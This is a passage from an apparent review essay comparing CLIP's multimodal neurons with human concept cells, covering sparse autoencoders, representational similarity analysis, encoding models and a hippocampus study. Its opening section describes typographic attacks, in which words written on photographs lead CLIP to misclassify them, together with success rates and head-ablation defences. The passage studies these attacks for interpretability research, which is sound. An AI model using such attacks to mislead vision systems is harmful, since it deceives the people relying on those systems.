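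| Text on the photograph | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

They had searched for texts that worked well, so these rates are not typical. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a broader benchmark on which typographic attacks reduced accuracy by an average of 26 per cent across 99 vision-language models.

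The attacks are some evidence that CLIP links words to meanings. Adding "meow" to an image could make the probe classify it as a Siamese cat, and adding dollar signs could make it classify it as a piggy bank, so the probe was not simply matching letters to the name of the class. But the attacks also show a difference between CLIP and people, because a person who sees "trash" written across a photograph of a dog still knows that it shows a dog.

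A classifier makes a mistake when it treats activity caused by a word as evidence that the object is present. Responding to the word is not itself a mistake, since a concept cell can also fire for a name, and the patient can still tell a name from a face. Whether responding to a word counts against a unit therefore depends on the unit's label. The word "trash" on a picture of a dog should activate a detector of the general theme of rubbish, but not a detector of waste containers. The unit that Goh and colleagues associate with waste containers responds to "trash", "waste" and "garbage", which fits the theme better, but it also responds to necklaces, which fit neither label.

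Later work suggests that CLIP keeps words and objects partly separate until late in its processing. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP that use a Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses attention heads to move information from the patches into a summary called the class token. They put misleading words on photographs and trained linear probes to identify either the object or the word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probe identified the word with over 99 per cent accuracy.

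They then looked for heads that attend strongly to text and switched off those whose removal helped, at most about 10 per cent of all heads. Accuracy on the misleading images used to choose the heads rose by more than 20 percentage points in every model. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1 point, partly because the procedure stopped before the drop exceeded that limit. But the drop also stayed within about 1 point on nearly all the other datasets of ordinary images they tried.

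Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found a similar division by another method. Some attention heads mostly carried information about objects and others mostly about written words, but many fell in between. Shifting the word heads' attention away from the image patches improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1 per cent.

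A photograph of a spider and the word "spider" look nothing alike, so any unit that responds to both must combine different visual evidence. Finding separate routes therefore does not show that CLIP lacks concepts. These experiments show that the network can recognise objects well without the word route, but not how the two routes meet in unit 244, which belongs to a ResNet with no attention heads before its final pooling layer.

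### Concepts or topics?

Goh and colleagues' comparison with topics comes from work on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Their examples support the comparison. A Barack Obama unit also responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" unit also responds to pictures of breakfast. They found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but the unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her.

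Some associations reflect prejudice in the training data. An "immigration" unit responds to Latin America, and a "terrorism" unit responds to the Middle East. Neither region is part of the word's meaning, but both may often appear alongside it in English-language captions. A unit that learned a topic from such captions would probably pick up these links, whereas someone who understands the concept can recognise that they are not part of it.

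Concept cells also sometimes respond to associated people, so CLIP's neurons differ from them in degree. Because CLIP's neurons respond to these associations, a label such as "Donald Trump" can't be taken to mean that the unit responds only to Donald Trump.

### Are single units the right place to look?

Whether single units are worth labelling depends partly on the layer. If $R$ is a rotation applied to every final image embedding $u$ and caption embedding $v$, then

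$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv)=u\cdot v,$$

so CLIP's training loss, which depends only on these dot products, does not change. A rotation mixes the coordinates, however, and a coordinate that stood for spiders could become a blend of many things. The loss therefore gives no reason for any one coordinate of the final embedding to represent a concept.

The layer that Goh and colleagues studied, by contrast, applies a function called ReLU to each unit separately, replacing negative values with zero, so rotating its activations would change what the network computes. In their experience, individual units there were easier to interpret than random directions. Even so, a concept may lie along a direction that combines many units.

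Researchers look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It learns a large set of directions $d_k$ and rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k z_k d_k,\qquad\text{with most } z_k=0.$$

Each direction, with its strength $z_k$, is called a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores features and CLIP's original units by how similar the images that activate each one are. In every layer tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best feature scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When people chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, they picked the set with the higher score 79 per cent of the time.

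Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring method, which rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1 and then uses them as weights. If a unit's activations ran from −6 to 40 standard deviations, an ordinary image with an activation of zero would have a weight of 6 ÷ 46, or 0.13. Ordinary images are so numerous that together they would outweigh the few that activate the unit strongly, so a unit as precise as the Trump unit could score badly. Autoencoder features avoid this problem because they are exactly zero for most images. The experiment also used a Vision Transformer, so it did not test the units that Goh and colleagues had labelled.

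Other evidence, which doesn't depend on that score, supports the same conclusion. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) examines how single units influence CLIP's output through later layers and finds that one unit can have large effects on images of several different concepts. Liu and colleagues argue that the attention head is the right level for separating words from objects. But a head carries information about many objects or many words, so it is too coarse to detect Spider-Man specifically.

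### Do images and captions share features?

Sparse autoencoders can also show whether CLIP uses the same features for pictures and captions. Here, "captions" means text given to the text encoder, not words that appear in a picture.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained autoencoders on the final embeddings of CLIP and three similar models. They measured how much of each feature's total activation came from images rather than captions. Almost all the features that accounted for most of the activation were active only for images or only for captions.

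The features may still have something in common, since many pointed in directions that barely distinguished images from captions. An autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each input, so if images give a feature slightly higher values than captions do, the autoencoder may keep it only for images. Rare features are also unreliable. In one of the models, 512 of 4,096 features accounted for about 99 per cent of the total activation. These were similar each time the researchers retrained the autoencoder, but the rest varied greatly. This particularly affects comparisons with concept cells, because a feature for one person would usually be rare.

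Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that a concept's directions in images and captions also differ. They trained separate autoencoders on images and captions, then picked the feature in each autoencoder that best identified each of 65 kinds of object. The average cosine distance between the two features' directions was 0.511, where 0 means identical and 1 means at right angles. The directions for a picture of a dog and the word "dog" in a caption are therefore typically related but far from the same. Lee and colleagues also proved that an autoencoder with enough features will tend to give such a concept separate features for images and captions, because this reconstructs both more accurately.

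A different training method produces the opposite result. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose final embeddings have 55,296 non-negative coordinates. Fewer than 1 in 200 are active for a typical input, yet the model classifies images about as accurately as an ordinary CLIP model trained for comparison. Most of its features respond to both images and captions. This is probably because the dot product of two non-negative vectors is zero unless they share an active coordinate, so an image and its caption can match only by activating some of the same features.

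One feature in Qin and colleagues' model responds only to the footballer David Beckham. CLIP-style training can therefore produce a single unit that links pictures of a person to their name in a caption. Qin and colleagues caution that their findings do not transfer directly to ordinary CLIP models, which lack the constraint that encourages such units.

### Can a network learn to read without captions?

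In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision models need training on language to respond to written words. They trained models on the images from a CLIP-style dataset without the captions, then connected each one to the same language model and asked questions about pictures, including charts and documents.

| Training | Score on text and charts |
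|---|---|
| CLIP, all images with captions | 36.1 |
| Vision only, all images | 26.8 |
| Vision only, images containing text | 33.2 |
| Vision only, charts, tables and documents | 40.4 |

With the right images, a vision-only model can beat CLIP on these questions, though most of its advantage came from charts. CLIP still scored higher on OCRBench, a test of text recognition, with 32.9 against 29.4 for the best vision-only model.

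The result shows that a network can learn to preserve the shapes of letters and words without captions. But the attached language model could be supplying the meaning, so the network itself may not link the word "spider" to a photograph of a spider. Fan and colleagues did not examine individual units, so it is unknown whether any of them respond to both. A unit's response to text is therefore weak evidence of language training, and a unit that responds to both a word and the thing it names is more informative.

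### How close is the match?

The table compares the two kinds of unit, using the human recordings already described.

| | Concept cells | CLIP's multimodal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Stimuli tested | About 100 pictures in a screening session, then new pictures and names | Up to millions of images, and English words drawn as images |
| Selectivity | Often one picture in 100, but probably several of the thousands of things a patient knows | Over 90% of the images that most activate the Trump unit relate to him; weaker activations are less specific |
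| Associates | Occasional responses, often about as strong as the original | Common responses, usually weaker |
| Written words | 27% of neurons that responded to one picture also responded to its name | Many examples, but no comparable percentage |
| Speech | Responses to the spoken name for 45% of identities in one study | None, because the image encoder receives no sound |
| Speed of learning | Not measured in these recordings, which mostly used familiar people and places | Gradual, over hundreds of millions of image-text pairs |
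| Share of units | 6% of neurons responded to one picture and its name | 76% of 50 sampled units were interpretable, but not all of these were multimodal |
| Evidence of use | Activity rises before recall, and patients can control it by thinking | Raising an emotion unit's activation raises the score of the matching word |

CLIP's multimodal neurons match concept cells most closely in the range of visual formats they respond to, as the Halle Berry and Spider-Man examples illustrate. But researchers picked out these two striking cases from many others. A fairer comparison would select the units in each system that respond to only one picture in a varied set, then count how many also respond to the written name of what it shows. Niediek and colleagues did this for human neurons, and most did not respond to the name. Goh and colleagues did not report an equivalent figure for CLIP.

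Learning is harder to compare. Qin and colleagues saved copies of their sparse model during training and found that most features already responded to both images and captions after 1 per cent of training, roughly 130 million image-text pairs. Some features later changed completely. The one that ended up responding to Beckham had earlier responded to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling. A feature can therefore respond to both images and captions well before it settles on one person.

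It is easier to test what a CLIP unit does than what a concept cell does, because researchers can change the unit's activation directly. Goh and colleagues estimated which units contribute most to the match between an image and a phrase such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy had no unit of its own, and the estimate combined a "success" unit with a "grumpy" one. To check their estimates, they gave the model a blank image, raised the activation of the top unit for each emotion, and confirmed that the score for the corresponding word increased. This shows that the units can influence CLIP's output in the expected direction. But the check covered only emotions, and a higher score for one word does not show that the unit affects only that concept.

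## How is a brain-similarity score computed, and can it single out one unit?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Choksi and colleagues used, and encoding models both take a brain region's responses and a model layer's activations to the same stimuli and produce one score for the whole layer. That score could support a claim about the Spider-Man unit only if it depended on the unit in a way that could not be reproduced by arranging the same information differently across the layer's units.

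### Representational similarity analysis

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, provide a typical example. They took existing brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places, and gave the same pictures to nine vision networks. The brain region was the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that helps people recognise objects. In outline, the comparison works as follows:

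1. For each picture, list the activity of every voxel in the region. This list is the picture's pattern in the brain. Its pattern in the network is the list of activations of every unit in a layer.
2. Measure the distance between the patterns for each pair of pictures, separately in the brain and the network.
3. Put the distances in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). With 62 pictures, there are 62 × 61 ÷ 2 = 1,891 pairs.
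4. Correlate the brain's table with the network's.

If $x_{ik}$ is the activation of unit $k$ for picture $i$, and the layer has $N$ units, the Euclidean distance between pictures $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}.$$

Many researchers instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two patterns, or correlation distance, which is 1 minus their Pearson correlation. The RSA score is then

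$$S=\operatorname{corr}\left(d^{\text{brain}}_{ij},\;d^{\text{model}}_{ij}\right)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j.$$

Storrs and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, so a model scores well if pairs that are far apart in the brain are also far apart in the model.

The distance formula adds up the differences over all the units, and the RDM keeps only the total, so it "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons" (*Statistical inference on representational geometries*).

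### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts the voxels one at a time. Let $y$ be a voxel's responses to a set of images, and let $X$ be the table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Ridge regression, a common choice, gives each unit a weight by minimising

$$\|y-Xw\|^2+\lambda\|w\|^2.$$

The left-hand term is the prediction error, and the right-hand term penalises large weights. A layer often has more units than there are images, so without the penalty many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly, and most would predict responses to new images badly.

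Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, applied this method to scans of four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images three times. They fitted the weights on 70 per cent of the images, used another 10 per cent to choose $\lambda$, and predicted the responses to the remaining 20 per cent. Their score was the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels. Other researchers report the share of variance explained on the held-out images,

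$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the voxel's average response. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than always guessing the average.

Ridge regression gives every unit its own weight, but these weights don't single out one unit, because the regression divides weight between units that behave alike. If two units have identical activations, each gets half the weight, even if the network uses only one of them. A large weight shows that a unit helps predict the voxel in combination with the others, which is compatible with many accounts of what the unit encodes.

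### Noise ceilings

Brain data are noisy, so even a perfect model would not score 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach with the data.

For an encoding model, they can use repeated presentations of the same image. Suppose a voxel's true responses vary across images with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and each measurement adds noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. After averaging over $m$ repeats, the highest possible score is

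$$R^2_{\max}=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2/m}.$$

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance and there are three repeats, the ceiling is 3/7, or 43 per cent. A model with an $R^2$ of 0.20 would explain 47 per cent of the variance that any model could explain.

For RSA, Storrs and colleagues compared people with each other. Let $D_s$ be the RDM of one of $K$ participants. They estimated an upper and a lower bound:

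$$\text{upper}=\frac1K\sum_s \operatorname{corr}(D_s,\bar D_{\text{all}}),\qquad \text{lower}=\frac1K\sum_s \operatorname{corr}(D_s,\bar D_{\text{others}}).$$

The upper bound is slightly too high because the average over all participants includes the tested participant's own noise. The lower bound leaves that participant out of the average. In their data, the squared correlation at the ceiling was about 0.16, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4. A model with a correlation of 0.3 would account for 0.09 ÷ 0.16, or 56 per cent, of the explainable variance.

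Normalised scores are easy to misread when the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.1, a model with a correlation of 0.05 explains 25 per cent of the explainable variance and a model with 0.07 explains 49 per cent. The second looks almost twice as good, although the raw correlations differ by only 0.02.

If we base the ceiling on differences between people, we also assume that these differences are noise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, point out that two people could compute the same thing with different patterns of activity. A model could then reach the ceiling and still lack something that both people compute.

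### Two networks with the same distances

In a simple example, the four stimuli are a photograph of person A, A's written name, a photograph of person B and B's written name. Network 1 has a concept unit and a format unit. The concept unit's activation is +1 for A and −1 for B, whatever the format. The format unit's activation is +1 for photographs and −1 for written names.

Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives network 2. If $c$ is the activation of the concept unit and $f$ is that of the format unit, the two units of network 2 have activations $(c-f)/\sqrt2$ and $(c+f)/\sqrt2$.

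| Stimulus | Network 1, concept unit | Network 1, format unit | Network 2, unit 1 | Network 2, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of A | +1 | +1 | 0 | +√2 |
| Name of A | +1 | −1 | +√2 | 0 |
| Photo of B | −1 | +1 | −√2 | 0 |
| Name of B | −1 | −1 | 0 | −√2 |

In network 2, unit 1 is positive only for A's name and unit 2 only for A's photograph. Neither unit responds the same way to a person's photograph and name, so network 2 has no unit with cross-format invariance.

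The distances are nevertheless the same in both networks. Two stimuli that share a person or a format are 2 apart, and two that share neither are 2√2 apart:

| | Photo of A | Name of A | Photo of B | Name of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2√2 |
| Name of A | 2 | 0 | 2√2 | 2 |
| Photo of B | 2 | 2√2 | 0 | 2 |
| Name of B | 2√2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Because the RDMs are identical, RSA gives the two networks the same score against any brain. The example includes negative activations, which CLIP's ReLU units never produce, but adding a constant to each unit's activations would remove the negative values without changing any distance.

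Both networks have a concept code, but only network 1 has a concept unit. In network 2, adding the two activations gives +√2 for both A stimuli and −√2 for both B stimuli, so a later layer could easily identify the person.

If a layer with a concept unit and a rotated version of that layer without one would get the same score, then by Bayes' rule observing that score cannot change the odds between them. A good score might make it more likely that the layer contains a concept code in some form, and so indirectly raise the probability of a concept unit, but it isn't evidence that the code is in one unit rather than a mixture of units.

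### Which scores change under rotation?

The same holds for layers with thousands of units. A rotation replaces each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them. In matrix form, it multiplies every pattern by a matrix $Q$ for which $Q^\top Q=I$, so

$$\|Qx_i-Qx_j\|^2=(x_i-x_j)^\top Q^\top Q\,(x_i-x_j)=\|x_i-x_j\|^2.$$

The lengths of the patterns, the angles between them and their Euclidean distances all stay the same, so the cosine distances do too.

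Ridge regression gives the same predictions too. Rotating the activations turns $X$ into $XQ^\top$, and the weights $Qw$ then do exactly what $w$ did before:

$$(XQ^\top)(Qw)=Xw,\qquad \|Qw\|=\|w\|.$$

The error and the penalty are both unchanged, so the best predictions are also unchanged for every $\lambda$. This no longer holds exactly if researchers first rescale each unit to have the same variance.

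Correlation distance is a partial exception. Pearson's correlation subtracts each pattern's average over the units, which removes the pattern's component along the all-ones direction, where every unit has the same value. A rotation is therefore guaranteed to leave correlation distances unchanged only if it preserves that direction. This restriction is weak, because rotations of the 2,560 units in the layer that contains the Spider-Man unit have about 3.3 million free angles, and keeping the all-ones direction fixed removes only 2,559 of them.

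Correlation distance is not useful with only two units, but it works if each unit has a partner whose activation has the opposite sign, so that every pattern averages zero. In both networks, the correlation distance is then 1 between stimuli that share a person or a format and 2 between those that share neither, even though still only network 1 has a concept unit.

Khosla and Williams show the effect of rotation in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Many of the 64 filters in its first layer detect edges at particular angles, but little sign of edge detectors remains after a random rotation. Measures that ignore rotation treat the original and rotated filters as equivalent.

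### What voxels add to the problem

A brain scan mixes signals from many neurons before the analysis begins. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte write in *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* that a voxel reflects the average activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. The Scientific American figure of about a million includes cells that aren't neurons.

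Suppose a voxel pools 100,000 neurons, of which 5 per cent are concept cells. A familiar person activates an estimated 0.2 per cent of neurons in the medial temporal lobe (MTL). If all of these are concept cells, a picture of Halle Berry would activate about 200 of the voxel's 5,000 concept cells. If each goes from 4 to 14 spikes a second, as the Jackie Chan neuron did, and all the other neurons stay at 4, the voxel's total rises by 0.5 per cent, from 400,000 to 402,000 spikes a second.

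A picture of Jennifer Aniston would activate a different 200 or so cells and raise the total by about the same amount. The voxel's signal could distinguish the two women only if the voxel contained more cells for one than for the other. If the cells are scattered at random, the typical imbalance is about $\sqrt{200+200}=20$ cells, which changes the total by 0.05 per cent. The voxel's average would therefore barely differ between the two women, even if the concept cells distinguished them perfectly.

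Comparing patterns over many voxels can recover some of what averaging hides. Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte model each voxel as a weighted sum of neurons, with weights drawn at random from a distribution that has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\Delta x_j$ is the difference in neuron $j$'s response to two stimuli, the expected squared difference in a voxel is

$$E\left[(\Delta v)^2\right]=\mu^2\Big(\sum_j \Delta x_j\Big)^2+\sigma^2\sum_j(\Delta x_j)^2.$$

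The left-hand term depends only on the total change in activity. It can be very large, because the voxel's weights are never negative and changes shared by all neurons add up. The right-hand term is proportional to the squared distance between the neurons' patterns. Subtracting each pattern's average over voxels removes the left-hand term, and correlation distance includes this subtraction. Under ideal conditions, the voxels then give the right relative distances between stimuli.

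Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte use this result to explain an earlier comparison of responses to 92 pictures of objects. Distances computed from human brain scans showed the same main categories as distances computed from 674 individual neurons in macaque monkeys. RSA on brain scans can therefore still be informative despite pooling.

However, voxels recover the distances between whole patterns of neural activity, and rotation leaves those distances unchanged. A hippocampus with concept cells would have the same expected distances between stimuli as one in which the same information was spread over mixtures of neurons.

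Real voxels also depart from the random-weights model because they pool neighbouring neurons rather than a random sample. A voxel can therefore reflect broad patterns in the tissue and cancel fine ones. For example, neurons in a part of the macaque brain that responds to faces carry clear information about whose face it is, but fMRI does not show this. *Why "Convergent Evidence" and "Representational Similarity Analysis" Fail as Methodological Principles* argues more broadly that brain measurements are not random projections of neural activity and that comparing RDMs across methods is valid only under certain conditions. Concept cells probably fit the random-weights model better than most neurons, because neighbours in the MTL typically respond to unrelated things. But this also makes their signals cancel almost completely within a voxel, and measurement noise can easily obscure what remains.

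### Matching units one by one

A natural response is to use a score that does depend on individual units. Khosla and Williams describe one for two networks with $N$ units each. It pairs every unit in one network with a unit in the other, and looks for the pairing with the highest average correlation:

$$s=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} r\left(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)}\right).$$

Here $a_i$ is the list of unit $i$'s activations for all the stimuli, $b_{\pi(i)}$ is the list for its partner, and $r$ is their correlation. The order of the units doesn't affect the score, but rotating them usually does. In the example above, network 1 scores 1 against a copy of itself but at most 0.71 against network 2, although RSA would give networks 1 and 2 a perfect score.

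Brains and models rarely have the same number of units, so Khosla and Williams also developed a "soft" version in which a unit can divide its match among several partners:

$$s_{\text{soft}}=\max_{P}\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,r(a_i,b_j).$$

The entries of $P$ cannot be negative. Each of the $N_a$ rows sums to $1/N_a$ and each of the $N_b$ columns sums to $1/N_b$, so every unit in both systems must be matched. A simpler method would match each unit in one system with the most similar unit in the other and ignore any left over, but this favours large networks. Khosla and Williams give the example of two three-unit networks with nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains copies of both. The simpler method finds a perfect match between the large network and each of the small ones, while soft matching gives a score of 50 per cent.

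In a comparison of four vision networks with human brain scans, ridge regression ranked the networks similarly in all three visual regions tested. Soft matching distinguished between the networks and between the regions, and it scored convolutional networks as closer than transformers to the region most associated with recognising objects. Individual tuning can therefore contain information that the usual scores leave out.

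A high correlation between paired units shows only that they respond similarly to the stimuli in the experiment, not what they encode. In the example, if researchers showed only the two photographs, network 1's concept unit and network 2's unit 2 would both respond more to A than to B, and researchers could not tell from the data that only the concept unit also responds to A's name. Because the score is an average over units, it could be high even if the Spider-Man unit had a poor match. With fMRI data, that unit's match would be a voxel, not a concept cell.

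### Do brains and networks share preferred axes?

According to the rotation argument, a layer's units are one possible set of axes among many. If brains and networks tend to arrive at the same axes, single units would be less arbitrary than this implies.

Khosla and Williams tested this by gradually rotating one network's activations and matching its units with those of another network at each step. The match was best before rotation and got steadily worse, whereas rotation would have made no difference on average if the original axes were arbitrary. This held for networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues later reported shared axes between people, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense, in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025).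 *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) introduces another similarity measure that depends on these axes.

The effect also appears in language models, although it is small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched voxels in the brain's language areas with single units in 12 models, using scans of people reading sentences. They chose the best unit for each voxel on some passages and tested the match on others. A random rotation reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and the correlation fell for all 12 models in both. But the best rotation the researchers found matched the brain better than the original units did, which is why they call the axes only "partially canonical".

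*Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a reason to expect shared axes, since the constraints of a task can favour particular ones. It argues that a hard task has few good solutions, so systems that solve it efficiently should end up alike, possibly down to single units. For example, neurons in the first visual area of the brain and units in the early layers of vision networks both detect edges. This is probably the best theoretical argument for inferring something about units from a similarity score, and it is more plausible for CLIP's image encoder than for a language model. De Varda and colleagues note that vision networks come much closer than language models to the best possible axes.

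However, the argument needs further assumptions to apply to the Spider-Man unit. CLIP and the hippocampus would have to perform the same task, but CLIP learned to match images with captions, and the hippocampus is important for memory. The evidence for shared axes also comes mostly from sensory areas and the language network. In many sensory areas, neighbouring neurons have similar preferences, so a voxel can have a clear preference too. A hippocampal voxel that pools cells for Halle Berry, a landmark and thousands of other things has no such simple preference that a CLIP unit could share.

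Shared axes also need not correspond to concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes "privileged" if something about the network encourages features to line up with them, but adds that features often don't. ReLU can encourage this alignment, and de Varda and colleagues suspect that Adam, a common training algorithm, can too, because it adjusts the update for each weight separately. They found almost no preference for the original axes in untrained language models, and the preference grew during training. They also note that a unit on a privileged axis can still respond to several unrelated things. It only has to carry more of the relevant information than a random mixture of units would.

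### High scores from different features

Two layers can contain the same information in different arrangements. Another problem is that two systems can get a high similarity score even when they respond to different properties of the stimuli.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the "mimic effect". In one of their examples, one system responds only to how shiny objects are and another only to their shape. If the shiny objects in the experiment are also round, as balloons and light bulbs are, both systems will represent the same objects as similar.

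To test whether this could happen with real brain data, they took pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques while recording from IT, and added a small patch to each one. They positioned the patches by object category, so that categories far apart in the monkeys' RDM had patches far apart in the picture. A network trained on these pictures learned to rely entirely on the patch, and its accuracy fell to about chance without it. Yet its RSA score with the monkeys' neurons was as high as that of a network trained on the original pictures.

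Two controls showed that the score came from the patches. The score was much lower when the patches' positions were unrelated to the monkeys' RDM, and it was also low when the researchers tested the networks on pictures without patches. Researchers can therefore expose a mimic by changing the stimuli, if they know what to change.

Dujmović and colleagues built the confound deliberately, and no ordinary set of photographs has patches that follow a monkey's RDM. But they argue that natural categories have confounds of their own. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes and ships in all three. A network that uses texture could therefore score as similar to a brain that uses shape, or to one that groups animals by meaning.

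The scores also often fail to separate models that work differently. In 2021, Storrs and colleagues found that nine networks, with between 8 and 201 layers, all matched human inferior temporal cortex about equally well after training and fitting. Fitting reweighted combinations of units to suit the brain data and improved the match by 124 per cent on average, while training the networks to recognise objects improved it by 57 per cent. So a good score after fitting shows that useful information is somewhere in the network, but the network may weight that information quite differently from the fitted version.

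Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, offer an explanation for why such different networks score alike. They found that many vision networks share a core set of dimensions, which account for most of their similarity to the human visual system. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its RSA score. So few dimensions cannot include a separate one for each person or thing that a network recognises. If the same is true of CLIP, it could lose almost everything that distinguishes Spider-Man from other people in costumes and still get nearly the same score.

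Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied what lies behind a network's match with human behaviour. They used 4.7 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out, and simulated the same choices with VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They found 68 properties, or dimensions, that best explained people's choices and 70 that best explained the network's. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar. But people relied mostly on meaning, such as whether something was food, while the network relied more on appearance, such as whether it was round or green, a difference that a single alignment score would not have revealed.

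A score gives more weight to features that cause larger differences in activity, even when both systems use the same features. Lampinen and colleagues describe small networks that learned two tasks at once. The easy task was to read a single input, and the hard one was to work out whether the sum of four inputs was odd. The networks performed both perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. RSA scored these networks as very similar to ones that could do only the easy task and very different from ones that could do only the hard task.

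A unit that responds to only one person is at a similar disadvantage. Suppose that, in a set of 62 pictures, one unit is on for the 31 that show living things and another is on only for the picture of Spider-Man. If both are equally active when on, the first adds to the squared distance for 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of pictures, and the second for only 61. The unit for living things therefore has about 16 times as much effect on the distances, although the Spider-Man unit may be just as important to the network when Spider-Man appears. If no picture in the set activates the Spider-Man unit, it adds nothing to any distance.

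Lampinen and colleagues warn that soft matching has a similar weakness because it relies on correlations between units. In their networks, even the units that carried the most information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one. A matching method could pair such a unit with a voxel, or even a neuron, because both respond to the easy feature.

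## Do multimodal models fit the human hippocampus better?

Choksi and colleagues ran what seems to be the only study that directly compares how well multimodal and other models fit the human hippocampus. They found that four multimodal models matched scans of the hippocampus better on average than eight vision models and three language models. But the difference between CLIP and an ordinary ResNet was not significant, and the group result depends on 30 voxels in each of five people. They presented the study at a machine-learning workshop in 2021 and published it in *Neural Networks* in 2022 with the same abstract.

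### How Choksi and colleagues compared the models

The scans came from an earlier experiment by Horikawa and Kamitani. Five healthy people looked at pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pressed a button whenever a picture appeared twice in a row. They saw 1,200 pictures once each and another 50 pictures 35 times each. Choksi and colleagues used only the 50, because averaging over many repeats gives a more reliable pattern of brain activity.

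They compared four regions: the hippocampus, the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex, the fusiform gyrus (a late visual area) and a larger visual region towards the back of the brain. With 50 pictures, each representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) covers 1,225 pairs. They used correlation distances and scored each model against each participant.

All the vision and multimodal models used a ResNet-50 to process images, which kept differences in architecture small:

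| Group | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | CLIP (RN50) | Matching 400 million images with their captions |
| Multimodal | TSM | Matching video, audio and text |
| Multimodal | VirTex | Writing captions for images |
| Multimodal | ICMLM | Filling in missing words in captions |
| Vision | ResNet-50 | Labelling ImageNet photographs |
| Vision | BiT-M | Labelling a much larger version of ImageNet |
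| Vision | AR-L2, AR-L4, AR-L8 | Labelling photographs with small changes designed to fool the network |
| Vision | SIN, SIN-IN, SIN-IN+FIN | Labelling restyled photographs that encourage the use of shape over texture, alone or with the originals |
| Language | BERT, GPT-2, CLIP's text encoder | Text, or text paired with images in the case of CLIP |

The image networks received the same 50 photographs as the participants. The language models cannot process photographs, so for each one they received the words "a photo of" followed by its ImageNet label.

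Choksi and colleagues found no significant differences between individual models, such as CLIP and ResNet, in the hippocampus. They suggest that five participants may have been too few. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which considers the sign and rank of each participant's difference. Five differences can have $2^5=32$ combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would therefore have found no significant difference even if CLIP had fit better than ResNet in all five people. The lack of significance is not evidence against CLIP, but there is also no statistical evidence that CLIP itself fits the hippocampus better than ResNet does.

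They then grouped the models by type. In the hippocampus, the multimodal group scored significantly higher than both the vision group and the language group (Welch's t-test, p < 0.05). It also reached the noise ceiling, which no group did in any other region. The pattern was similar with cosine distances or rank correlations, so the result does not depend on one metric.

The multimodal models also tended to do better in the other regions, significantly so in the fusiform gyrus. The fusiform gyrus is a visual area, but the hypothesis was about concept cells in the hippocampus. If multimodal training improves the match in both places, the improvement may have little to do with concept cells.

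### Why the analysis used only 30 voxels

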